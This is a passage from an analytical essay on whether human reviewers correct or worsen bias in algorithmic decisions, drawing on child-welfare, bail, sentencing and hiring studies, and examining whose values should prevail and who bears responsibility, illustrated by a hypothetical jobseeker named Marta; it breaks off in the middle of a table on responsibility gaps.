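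For over a year a technical fault fed wrong values into the tool, so staff saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 reports. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30 per cent of the rest. When the displayed score triggered a mandatory investigation, staff investigated 66 per cent of cases overall, and 57 per cent of those where the correct score would not have required it.

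Staff could do this because they still had the county records that the tool had misread, and had learned to use them before the tool existed. They may not have noticed the errors in the scores, since someone who read the records and ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern. Staff didn't ignore the score entirely, because the investigation rate for families whose correct score was in the mandatory range rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the tool arrived.

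This protection may weaken as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced.

The wrong scores were also easier for reviewers to correct than bias would be. The tool had misread accurate records, so anyone who opened the file could do better. But if officials have watched one group more closely for years, that group's files are longer, and a careful reader may absorb the same bias as the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear change in racial gaps after the tool was introduced.

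### Allegheny County: the racial gap

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions staff made using the tool between August 2016 and May 2018 to the outcome if every child with a score of 15 or more had been investigated. Under the tool alone, 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of White children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's decisions was 9 percentage points.

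The county then told the researchers that some identification numbers in their data were wrong. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
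| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held up, but the first row changes its meaning by showing that staff decided almost exactly the same way with the tool as without it. They reduced the gap only in comparison with a policy of letting the software decide alone, which nobody had adopted. The tool's defenders have called this comparison "purely theoretical". It is still useful, because a county that is short of money might one day adopt that policy.

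The comparison also isn't quite like for like, because in the corrected data, following the tool alone would have meant investigating 58 per cent of all children, while staff investigated about 47 per cent of the Black and White children. But with a stricter threshold, the tool's racial gap would still have been wider than the staff's. Investigating only the children it flagged as mandatory would have covered 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of White children, a gap of 11.7 points.

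Overrides narrow the gap in approval rates between groups even when reviewers make them at random, so a narrower gap is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. Suppose software approves 100 of 200 people in one group and 60 of 200 in another, a gap of 20 percentage points, and reviewers reverse a random quarter of all recommendations. On average, the first group loses 25 approvals and gains 25, leaving it at 100, while the second loses 15 and gains 35, bringing it to 80. The gap falls to 10 percentage points.

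Reversing a share *v* of recommendations at random multiplies the gap by 1 − 2*v*. In the original Allegheny data, staff departed from the hypothetical tool for about 36 per cent of children. Random departures at that rate would have cut the gap from 20 points to about 6, a larger cut than the staff made. The staff's response to the wrong scores shows that they weren't deciding at random, but the size of the reduction can't prove this.

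The caseworkers' reasons are better evidence. In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched nine caseworkers and four supervisors at work and then interviewed them. Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, and too low if they didn't. The county has records of parents who use the public clinic but not of those who see a private therapist. Black families in such systems have more of this history on average, so a caseworker who discounts it will narrow the racial gap even without thinking about race.

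In one case, the family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the caseworker correctly guessed that the score would be high (it was 20, the maximum). But the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating the home.

Five other caseworkers said they deliberately considered race because the people who report families may be biased. One was handling the case of a fifteen-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and seven fillings. His dentist had spent five years trying to get him to come in but had never reported the family, which the caseworker attributed to the boy being White.

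These explanations fit the figures, but the researchers had shown staff statistics on racial gaps before asking how they made fair decisions. The researchers also asked about decisions from three to five years earlier, when the county used an older version of the tool. The staff may well have described themselves as more thoughtful than they were.

### When the software corrects the staff

The racial gap in the staff's own decisions may also have been unfair. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (July 2026), studied 79,725 reports of neglect to Allegheny County between 2010 and 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Real differences in danger could explain some of that gap, but the researchers estimated that it was still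 between 8.8 and 10.5 points for children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

After the tool arrived, the overall gap fell by 3.3 points. Most of the change came from families with the highest scores, for whom investigation was the default and screening out required a supervisor's approval. So the part of the system that left staff the least freedom seems to have narrowed the gap the most. Some of the narrowing probably came from investigating more White families, because investigations of the highest-risk cases rose for both groups after 2016, slightly more for White children. That is progress only if those investigations helped the children. Rittenhouse and colleagues think they did, because both missed cases and needless investigations, judged by which children the county later removed from home, became rarer for both groups.

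Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. The corrected figures from the earlier study show a much smaller fall, from 7.8 to 7.1 points, though they cover fewer years and count children, while the newer study counts reports. Both studies show a fall, and neither supports the idea that the tool made the staff's decisions more unequal.

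A randomised trial gives clearer evidence on whether human reviewers correct algorithmic errors or algorithms help correct human ones. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial, which covered 4,681 children and took place at a child protection agency in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. The teams could look up a risk score for a random selection of families.

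When teams could not see the risk scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similar one. When they could see the scores, they treated the two groups about equally. The software thus appears to have corrected the staff's bias against low-risk Black families. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Under that rule, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the staff did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to them. The staff therefore also appear to have corrected a bias in the software.

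This result is the most encouraging in the field, but it is based on very few people. Only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups behind the 60-point gap had as few as 23 children, so the true gap was probably smaller. The trial also found about a fifth fewer hospital admissions for injuries among children whose team could see the score, and harm seemed to decrease most in disadvantaged groups. An earlier version of the paper reported strong statistical evidence for this larger decrease, but that evidence came from an error in how the researchers used their statistics software. The corrected estimates still show a larger decrease in disadvantaged groups, but it could be due to chance.

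The teams did not achieve this by following the scores, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent family changes more often, which suggests that a quick summary of past events left them more time to discuss the family's current situation.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. If a score contradicted their own view, they tended to say that the software relied too much on the family's past. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. When reviewers respond this way, little of a tool's bias or benefit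 will reach their decisions, so how fairly families are treated will depend on how fair the caseworkers already were.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky is the standard counterexample to the claim that human review corrects bias. The state recommended release without payment for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, which made bail judges more lenient in borderline cases. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined the effect on racial gaps. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, judges who saw the recommendations treated Black and White defendants more unequally than judges had before, and more unequally than the recommendations alone would have.

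De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the wider gap had two sources. Judges in counties with more White residents followed the recommendations more often, so White defendants benefited more. As in the example of the North and South offices, this would have produced a statewide gap even if every judge had treated both groups alike. Judges also overrode recommendations of low and moderate risk more often when the defendant was Black. Better training for individual judges might reduce this second source of the gap but would not affect the first.

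The economists Stevenson and Doleac studied the Virginia sentencing tool whose recommendation appeared as a ticked box. They compared defendants who scored just above or below the cut-off for the recommendation, and who should be alike in most other ways. Green cites their work, along with Albright's, as evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

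Virginia's judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants, whose age gave them high risk scores. Many people would defend this departure from the algorithm because courts have long regarded young people as less to blame, even though they reoffend more often. A table of override rates by group would not show whether judges were acting on such a principle or out of prejudice.

These tools date from the 2000s and 2010s, and the judges who used them had little experience with risk scores. The findings show how judges' discretion affected outcomes in those courts, but they are poor evidence of how a judge would respond to a current system that can discuss a case in plain language. Such a system might be more persuasive, which could make decisions better or worse.

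### Recruiters and lenders

Two experiments from 2025 tested reviewers with software that the researchers had chosen because it was biased. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from software. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either. Their review did not prevent the discrimination, and their own biases still affected the results when they used the fair system.

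The equal rates are to be expected from the detection calculation, because people who see one application at a time have little chance of telling a fair system from an unfair one. Participants may also have lacked the motive to correct bias, since they said in later interviews that they put their company's interests before fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override, which suggests that some would have acted if their employer had told them that fairness was part of the job.

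The second experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, tested how simulated AI recommendations affected 528 people's choices between job applicants of different races for 16 occupations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants chose the recommended applicants up to 90 per cent of the time.

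This is worse than a failure to correct bias, because the reviewers started with no measurable preference and adopted the software's. The experiment was a hard test, however, because the researchers had matched the quality of the applications. Nothing in the files gave a reviewer a reason to disagree, and agreeing did the imaginary employer no harm. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee may look more closely. But many real shortlists also contain several people of similar quality, and a small push from the software matters most in those decisions.

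Encouragingly, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13 per cent more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotypes. Such a test is cheap, but the experiment can't show whether the effect would last through a month of ordinary work.

### Why the results differ

Allegheny's staff could consult the family's records, the details of the call, and their colleagues, while participants in the hiring experiment had only an application and a recommendation. This difference probably explains more than any other, because useful overrides tend to come from people who have relevant information that the software lacks, as the best bail judges did. Police in London who had to check matches from live facial recognition had little information beyond the two faces, and according to research that Green cites, they believed the matches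 about three times as often as they should have.

Extra knowledge isn't enough to narrow the gap, since Kentucky's judges also knew more than the algorithm did and the gap still grew. Review tends to pull results towards the reviewers' own habits, so it narrows a gap when the reviewers are fairer than the software and widens it when they are less fair. Allegheny fits this rule because the staff's gap without the tool was less than half of the tool's. The rule doesn't predict Kentucky's result, which was worse than that of either the judges or the algorithm alone. This can happen when reviewers accept lenient advice more readily for some groups than for others. It is the most worrying result for an office because testing the software and the staff separately would not reveal it.

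The results also depend on what researchers count as a correct decision. Cheng and colleagues first counted an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or was the subject of another report. By this measure, the tool was correct for 51 per cent of children and the staff for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the staff, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate.

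The staff rejected the measure itself. Divorced parents sometimes report each other out of spite, so a second report may mean nothing. Only the agency can place a child in foster care, so a prediction of high risk is more likely to be counted as "correct" if the agency investigates the family. Suppose 100 children in each of two groups are in danger, and the agency investigates 60 of them in the first group and 30 in the second. If every investigation finds the danger, the agency's records will show twice as many endangered children in the first group. Software trained on those records will give that group higher risk scores. A reviewer who treats the two groups alike will disagree with the software, and anyone who checks the decisions against the records will conclude that the reviewer was wrong.

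Researchers can avoid this problem by using a measure that the agency doesn't produce. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, because a broken arm appears there whether or not a social worker has visited the home. Hospital records have their own bias, since some parents avoid doctors, but the researchers found no significant change in how often families went to hospital overall. An employment office could use tax records to see who found work, although these would still reflect any prejudice among employers.

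Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works, and to submit the evidence for public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. The demand is reasonable, and the Colorado trial shows that an agency can meet part of it. The trial also shows that this is much harder for small groups. It included 170 Black children, about 85 with the score and 85 without it, but detecting a change from 40 to 30 per cent takes about 350 of each. A county with few Black families may never be able to prove on its own that its reviewers treat them fairly, and would have to pool its results with other counties that use the same tool in the same way.

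## Whose values should prevail

Even perfect evidence about how reviewers decide would not settle every disagreement. Suppose Marta's office keeps its courses for people with scores above 30 because it wants as many people as possible in work by the summer. Her adviser thinks the courses should go to those who will struggle most without them. Both accept her score of 22 and agree that a course would help her a little and a stronger candidate more. They disagree about what the courses are for, so one of them has to give way.

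### The case for the commissioning body

The office's aims usually come from people whom voters can remove. A minister or a city council decides how much to spend on training and who should come first, and an adviser who quietly applies other priorities overrules them without having stood for election. Schmidt and Scott (2021), in *Regulatory discretion*, warn that officials' discretion can threaten the rule of law because it moves decisions from legislators to agencies and front-line staff, and because officials may not apply norms of fairness and equality uniformly.

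The commissioning body can also see totals, which an adviser looking at one file cannot. The adviser's better knowledge of each jobseeker doesn't make up for this. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that even a reviewer who could predict perfectly who will find work could go wrong without knowing the commissioning body's aims. Suppose one place is left on a course that would raise a young welder's chance of a job from 50 to 80 per cent and Marta's from 22 to 40 per cent. An adviser who knows these figures exactly still can't tell who should get the place until somebody decides whether the larger gain or the greater need comes first.

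Another value is consistency, which *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) traces to Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose two advisers see many borderline jobseekers with identical records, and one approves 60 per cent of them while the other approves 20 per cent. If two such jobseekers go to different advisers, the chance that they get different answers is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, even though their records are identical.

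But someone has to decide which cases are alike. Binns gives the example of a college that believes disadvantage lowers one group's scores on an entrance test by an average of 100 points. It could treat a score of 1500 from that group as equal to 1600 from anyone else. The college would be consistent with or without this adjustment, and whether to make it is a value judgement. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that in a society with structural injustice, algorithms alone lack a sufficiently nuanced model of which cases are relevantly similar. Although consistency is a good reason to have a common rule, it is therefore a weak reason to keep the office's current one.

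### Aims that nobody announced

The argument from mandate fails if the people with the mandate never chose the aim. Poland's 2014 statute on job centres required help to be appropriate to each jobseeker's needs, and left staff to decide what that meant in each case. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found in internal documents that the labour ministry had tuned its profiling tool to put about 20 per cent of jobseekers in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent without telling parliament or the public. The ministry estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people.

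The questionnaire also reflected aims that no law had set. One question was about what jobseekers could do to improve their chances, and the ministry's handbook treated willingness to work without a contract as a sign of the right attitude, although Poland's labour code requires a written one. A clerk who moved a homeless man from profile III to profile II overrode the ministry's algorithm but arguably followed parliament's instruction more closely than the ministry had.

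The ministry did need a way to ration places on employment schemes. In 2011, fewer than 13 in 100 registered jobseekers got one. Before the reform, about 90 per cent of jobseekers belonged to a priority group, so job centres could choose almost freely whom to help. People can challenge a ministry that rations openly, but this one kept its formula secret until a court ruled that it was public information.

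Tschiatschek and colleagues acknowledge that their model is top-down and technocratic, meaning experts or officials choose the algorithm and its direction. They mention that the choice could instead come from a public opinion poll or an elected representative. But an election gives a minister only weak authority for a threshold that the minister has never seen and voters have never heard of.

Legislators also often give officials discretion on purpose. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur distinguish between conditional and goal-oriented law, following Bovens and Zouridis's *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). Under a conditional law, anyone who meets certain conditions gets a certain result, and a programmer can turn this into code fairly directly. A goal-oriented law lists the interests that officials must consider and lets them decide how to weigh them. If parliament has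 told officials to weigh each case, an office that makes them follow a fixed threshold departs from that mandate.

Sometimes the instructions are unclear. The political theorist Zacka (2018), who spent eight months doing fieldwork at an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, describes how such agencies inherit vague and conflicting directives. These directives leave a great deal to front-line staff, and the public expects those staff to remain sensitive to several values at once. An adviser in that position can't simply obey, because there is no single instruction to follow.

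### The case for the reviewer

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgement on the ground that only it can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

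A predictive model generalises by design. It gives two people with the same recorded features the same result, based on what happened to earlier people with similar features. Recording more features makes the groups of similar people smaller, but each person still gets their group's result. As Binns pointed out in the earlier paper, this applies even to techniques that computer scientists call individually fair, because they too represent people only by their features.

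Suppose a jobseeker called Tomas has the same record as Marta. Last year he gave up his place on a course so that a woman with a sick child could take it. The form has no box for this, and giving up the place has no effect on his chances of finding work. An adviser may still reasonably think that the office owes him a place.

People generalise too. An adviser with twenty years' experience understands Tomas partly through the hundreds of jobseekers who came before him, and could hardly do the job otherwise. No reviewer achieves strictly individual justice, but a reviewer can listen to a reason that the form's designers didn't anticipate and decide that it matters.

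The American political scientist Michael Lipsky makes a more practical argument in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He argues that teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers decide so much for themselves that their decisions together become the policy citizens experience. Police officers can't arrest everyone they see breaking a law. Welfare rules are so long, and change so often, that staff can enforce only some of them. Prison guards can report inmates for "silent insolence", but must judge for themselves which looks count as insolent.

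Lipsky doubts that more rules could end this. Some situations are too complicated for written instructions, and others require a response to the person involved. The public wants judges to be impartial but also to notice what was unusual about a particular crime. Reformers therefore tend to restrict discretion, then expand it again when the results seem heartless.

This explains why officials' values have so much influence, but it doesn't show that they should. Lipsky acknowledges that front-line staff have too many cases and too little time, and that at worst they give in to favouritism, stereotypes and routine.

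Advisers without prejudice can also distribute exceptions unfairly. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, mention evidence that women ask for exceptions less often than men. If 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women ask for one, and the advisers treat both groups alike by granting half of their requests, 20 men and 10 women get an exception. Binns sees this kind of inequality as a problem for anyone who relies on humans in the loop, because some people may get individual attention while others get only the software's answer.

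### From the front desk to the design team

Bovens and Zouridis argued that software moves discretion to other people, although an office that worries about favouritism may hope that it removes discretion altogether. In some large public agencies, the officials who used to deal with clients had vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Zouridis, Van Eck and Bovens (2020) contrast these "system-level bureaucracies" with the older practice of applying human judgement to each case. The people who built the model have now decided how much care duties should count against every carer in the country, a decision that Marta's adviser once made for her.

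Moving choices from clerks to a central formula means each choice affects far more people. A prejudiced Polish clerk could harm a couple of hundred jobseekers at most, while the ministry could reclassify a thousand times as many by changing a few numbers. But a single formula, if published, is much easier to inspect than the habits of thousands of clerks.

The new power sometimes goes to officials rather than programmers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that ministry officials and job centre staff wrote the Polish questions and agreed on the points in discussions, mostly before parliament had passed the law the tool was supposed to apply. A statistician joined late, largely to make the results fit the chosen proportions. Some of those involved saw the tool as a way around a law they disliked and couldn't change. A government can use an algorithm to make an unpopular decision without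 defending it in parliament.

Designers also can't foresee every case. Alkhatib and Bernstein use the term "street-level algorithms" for systems that make decisions about people, and compare them with Lipsky's officials. In 2008, mothers protested when Facebook removed pictures of them breastfeeding. The company then allowed such pictures, and its moderators had to decide whether the exception applied if the baby wasn't feeding, or if the child was much older. They could discuss what the rule was for before they decided. A classifier applies the boundary it has learned, sometimes with great confidence, and can improve only after someone points out the mistake. Collecting more data may not help, because even a dataset ten times larger might contain only one more example of a very rare case.

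The contrast is weaker now than it was in 2019, because a current language model can consider a rule's purpose and how an unusual case fits it before recommending anything. The argument still applies to the scoring models that many offices use. Even if a system can reason about Tomas's case, somebody must decide how much his generosity should count.

### Two overrides that look the same

Suppose two men at Marta's office each have a score of 24, and the software recommends no course for either. One adviser approves a course for the first man because his wife died in the spring and he has hardly left the house since. Another adviser approves a course for the second man because the two of them grew up in the same village, though this adviser would have refused an immigrant in the same position. Both advisers write "personal circumstances, highly motivated".

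No rule based on override rates could distinguish these two decisions, because each counts as one override. Counting overrides by group might reveal the favouritism if it happened thirty times, but it might also make a merciful adviser look biased in a district where most of the bereaved jobseekers came from one group.

Leaving advisers free to respond to unforeseen cases would permit both the favouritism and the mercy, and moving all discretion to the designers would prevent both. The two decisions differ in whether the adviser would have done the same for someone else in the same situation. The office could test this by giving its advisers invented files that describe a bereaved jobseeker and differ only in name and birthplace. Advisers may behave better than usual in such a test, but if one helps only the local man, the office has evidence of favouritism that it could not get from override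 rates.

The office can also ask whether it would be willing to publish the reason as a rule. It would publish "recently bereaved jobseekers may get a course" but not "men from my village may get a course".

This suggests that the commissioning body should decide what the courses are for, as long as it has the legal power to do so and has announced its decision. Reviewers should decide whether a case involves something the body overlooked when it set the aim, and should give a reason that could apply to other cases. An adviser who thinks the aim is wrong should argue for changing it rather than work around it case by case. If the body has kept its aims secret or set aims that conflict with the statute, its claim to obedience is much weaker, and advisers should follow the statute.

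Marta's adviser therefore shouldn't approve her course just because people with poor prospects deserve more help. But the adviser can approve it because Marta's old employer would take her back if she learned the new payroll software. An office that wants people in work by the summer would surely want the adviser to consider that.

### An agent with more than one principal

In economists' terms, the commissioning body is the principal and the adviser is its agent, and their interests can differ even if everyone is honest. Lipsky explains that managers want results at a reasonable cost, while front-line staff have to get through the queue and want to keep their independence. Judges in Boston, for example, could send defendants to counselling or job-training programmes, which spared the judges a choice between prison and release without any penalty. They sent more people than the programmes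 could take, sometimes ignoring the entry rules meant to make the programmes effective. The programmes found it hard to refuse because they depended on the judges for referrals.

A principal can respond by monitoring agents more closely or rewarding them for results. But the office employs advisers partly because they learn things that aren't in the file, and it can't easily check those things. Lipsky adds that managers can enforce only a few priorities at a time, because treating everything as a priority is the same as having none.

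The principal-agent model also treats the principal's aims as the standard, which assumes an answer to the question of whose values should prevail. Tschiatschek and colleagues deliberately build their model on the values the commissioning body has chosen. In Poland, the ministry was parliament's agent, but it used its control of the formula to pursue aims that parliament hadn't approved. A clerk who went against the ministry could therefore still be loyal to the law.

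### Four levels of explanation

Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to missing information. They distinguish four parts of the process that could be explained to reviewers and commissioning bodies.

| What the explanation covers | The question in Marta's case | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Why is her score 22? | Reading time, and a risk of false confidence |
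| Recommendation | Why does a score of 22 mean no course? | The office has to defend its threshold |
| Reviewer's decision | Why did her adviser follow or override the recommendation? | Advisers' time, and some loss of jobseekers' privacy |
| Social effect | What will many such decisions do to unemployment among women or carers? | Forecasts, which may be wrong |

Most existing explanation techniques deal with the prediction and the recommendation. Such explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct, as happened in an experiment that Tschiatschek and colleagues cite. These explanations also would not tell Marta's adviser what the office hopes to achieve.

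A reviewer's decision is harder to explain than the software's output because it may depend on something only the reviewer saw, or on a prejudice the reviewer isn't aware of. The body that commissioned the software still needs some explanation of these decisions, because otherwise it knows only how the software behaves without people.

The social effect matters because a decision that fits the office's aims this year can work against them later. Suppose the office refuses courses to people with low scores. They stay out of work longer, which lowers their scores further and makes them less likely to get a course next year. Neither the adviser nor the office would notice this from one round of decisions. A forecast might show it, but it would depend on guesses about the economy, future laws and the advisers.

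### Sharing aims, showing totals, inferring values and capping overrides

The simplest remedy is to tell advisers what the office wants. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest interviewing the people in charge about their aims and how much each one matters, drafting a formal objective, and revising it until they recognise it as theirs. The office could also show advisers examples of cases where it would want them to override the algorithm. The main drawback is political, because a minister who has to write down that ten more jobs for young people are worth six for carers will make enemies. Many ministers would rather leave such trade-offs vague.

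Written aims can also distort the work. In *The dark side of public values in algorithmic systems*, Moats, Ruckenstein and colleagues draw on ethnographic studies in five European countries to warn that values can produce the opposite of what people intended when they are disconnected from local circumstances or from the staff who must apply them. They list "value narrowing" and "value tickboxing" among the problems. If Marta's office reduced equal access to equal approval rates, its advisers could meet the target by sending immigrants on the shortest and cheapest courses.

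Running totals would show advisers how the office is doing while they can still affect the result, but they also make a jobseeker's chances depend on the date. Suppose the office wants to approve 80 of 200 immigrants (40 per cent) for a course, but has approved only 50 after 150 appointments. It must then approve 30 of the last 50, so immigrants who apply in December have a 60 per cent chance, compared with 33 per cent for those who applied earlier. Seeing the total every day also encourages advisers to decide by birthplace, which may be unlawful discrimination. It would be better for managers to look at the totals each month and ask why they have drifted from the target.

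Tschiatschek and colleagues also propose inferring reviewers' values from their decisions, comparing them with the intended values, and instructing particular reviewers accordingly. In their housing experiment, however, very different values led to almost the same decisions, which is a reason for caution. Suppose an adviser has approved courses for 12 carers against the software's advice, and 11 of them were women. The adviser may favour carers, or women, or may have found 12 outdated records. Advisers who know that software is being used to assess their values may also stop making unusual decisions, including good ones.

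Such an analysis is more useful for deciding whom to interview. If reviewers change many decisions, Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest interviewing them to find out what they are trying to achieve. The office may learn that its advisers are prejudiced, or that its own aim makes no sense in a town where the main factory has just closed.

A cap on overrides is the cheapest remedy to run and the crudest. It limits the total damage but doesn't stop advisers from using the whole allowance on their favourites. Suppose the cap is 20 in 1,000, and a fault leaves 60 jobseekers with outdated records. The advisers can help only a third of them, even if they know exactly what is wrong. An adviser who has used up the allowance by October also has little reason to listen carefully in November. A cap is sensible when reviewers have a record of making things worse. Otherwise, an office would do better to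 examine the reasons of advisers who override unusually often, which Tschiatschek and colleagues also recommend.

### What the jobseeker wants

None of these remedies gives Marta a say. Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses a system and neglects the person whose future it shapes. Even a caseworker with excellent judgement may leave that person no room to question or influence the decision.

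Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for decisions that change a person's life, are hard to reverse and close off another possible life. People can also drift into such a change through small steps. In an illusion of opting, a person seems to make a meaningful choice, but a system has already shaped which futures look realistic or desirable.

Suppose the office offers Marta three short courses, all in care work, because people with her record often find jobs in that field. She picks one. Five years later she is a care assistant, and her bookkeeping skills are out of date. A right of appeal would not have helped her, because the office gave her the course she chose. Ji makes a similar criticism of research on recourse, which looks for ways to reverse an unfavourable decision. This research usually takes the goal as given, such as getting a loan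 or a job, without examining whether the person had a chance to form or question it.

Ji makes three demands of AI systems and the institutions that use them:

- *Existential honesty* means admitting what a prediction can't settle. A score may indicate how likely Marta is to find work as a care assistant, but not whether she would want that life.
- *Ecological rationality* means fitting advice to people's actual circumstances. Someone with savings and well-informed friends can treat a recommendation as one opinion among several, while someone without them may have nothing else to go on.
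- *Counterfactual reparation* means keeping a record of the assumptions behind a recommendation and giving people a second chance if it led them the wrong way.

This is a philosophical argument, and Ji doesn't measure how often such illusions occur. The paper opens with a chatbot that invented a publishing contract for a security guard in China who wrote poetry, a case very different from a training recommendation. Many of an employment office's decisions are also small and easy to reverse. But the criticism of oversight research is fair, and it also applies to the debate between reviewers and commissioning bodies, because both may want to help Marta and be wrong about what she would consider help.

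Giving jobseekers more influence has drawbacks too. If the office reserves ten places for people it previously sent on the wrong course, ten others have to wait. Appeals take up staff time, and people who know how the score works may adjust their answers, which was the Polish ministry's excuse for secrecy. Alkhatib and Bernstein suggest sending appeals to someone without a conflict of interest and letting people see anonymised cases that the software treated as similar to theirs. Marta could then point out that none of those people had a former employer waiting for them.

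An easier step is to ask her what she wants before anyone looks at the score. She would probably mention the payroll software, and the adviser would have her plan in writing before the recommendation appeared. The office might still turn her down because it has more applicants than places, but it would at least know what she wanted.

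## Who is responsible for the decision

Marta's office turns her down because of the old entry about her mother. A year later, still out of work, she complains. A manager opens the file, finds her adviser's signature, and concludes that the adviser approved the refusal and is therefore responsible for it.

Blaming software for a decision seems pointless. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, shows a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation warning that a computer can't be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. A signature on an algorithmic decision proves only that somebody signed it, although an office that adds one seems to be following this advice.

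### What the manager's argument assumes

The manager can be wrong in assuming that the adviser controlled the decision, or that the adviser knew or should have known what was wrong with it.

The adviser lacks control if they know about the nursing home but need a supervisor's approval for an override, and the supervisor rejects every request because the training budget is spent. The adviser then signs a decision that somebody else made. The adviser lacks knowledge if they can override freely, but Marta doesn't mention the move and the entry looks current.

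Ignorance doesn't always excuse the adviser. If the form asks the adviser to confirm a jobseeker's care duties, and the adviser ticks the box without asking, the adviser should have known about them. Philosophers often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice in this way. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but could have decided not to drink. The same reasoning can shift responsibility from the adviser to managers if they cut appointments to five minutes knowing that advisers would stop asking questions.

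Others can be responsible even if the adviser is, though the manager may also assume they can't be. If the adviser ticked the box carelessly, and the supplier knew that such entries go out of date and told nobody, both are at fault.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that some machines cause harm for which nobody has the control and knowledge that responsibility requires. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user by explaining in the operating manual what to expect. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

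A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to its users' movements. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a system also learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of the process. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

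Matthias dismissed the seemingly obvious remedy, a human reviewer, in a footnote. His example was software used to look for lung cancer cells where no experienced pathologist is available. He argued that if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the machine. This argument is less convincing for an employment office, which has advisers anyway and may buy software to help them. It works better against an office that buys software to save its advisers' time.

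The model that scores Marta stays the same between updates, so her refusal doesn't require a machine that learns. Anyone could have predicted that records go out of date. Matthias has since emphasised power more than technology. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore every rule.

Other philosophers doubt that the gap is a single new problem. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that much of the debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, especially about the significance of reactions such as resentment. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which correspond roughly to the manager's two assumptions.

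### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four problems. The table applies them to Marta's office.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
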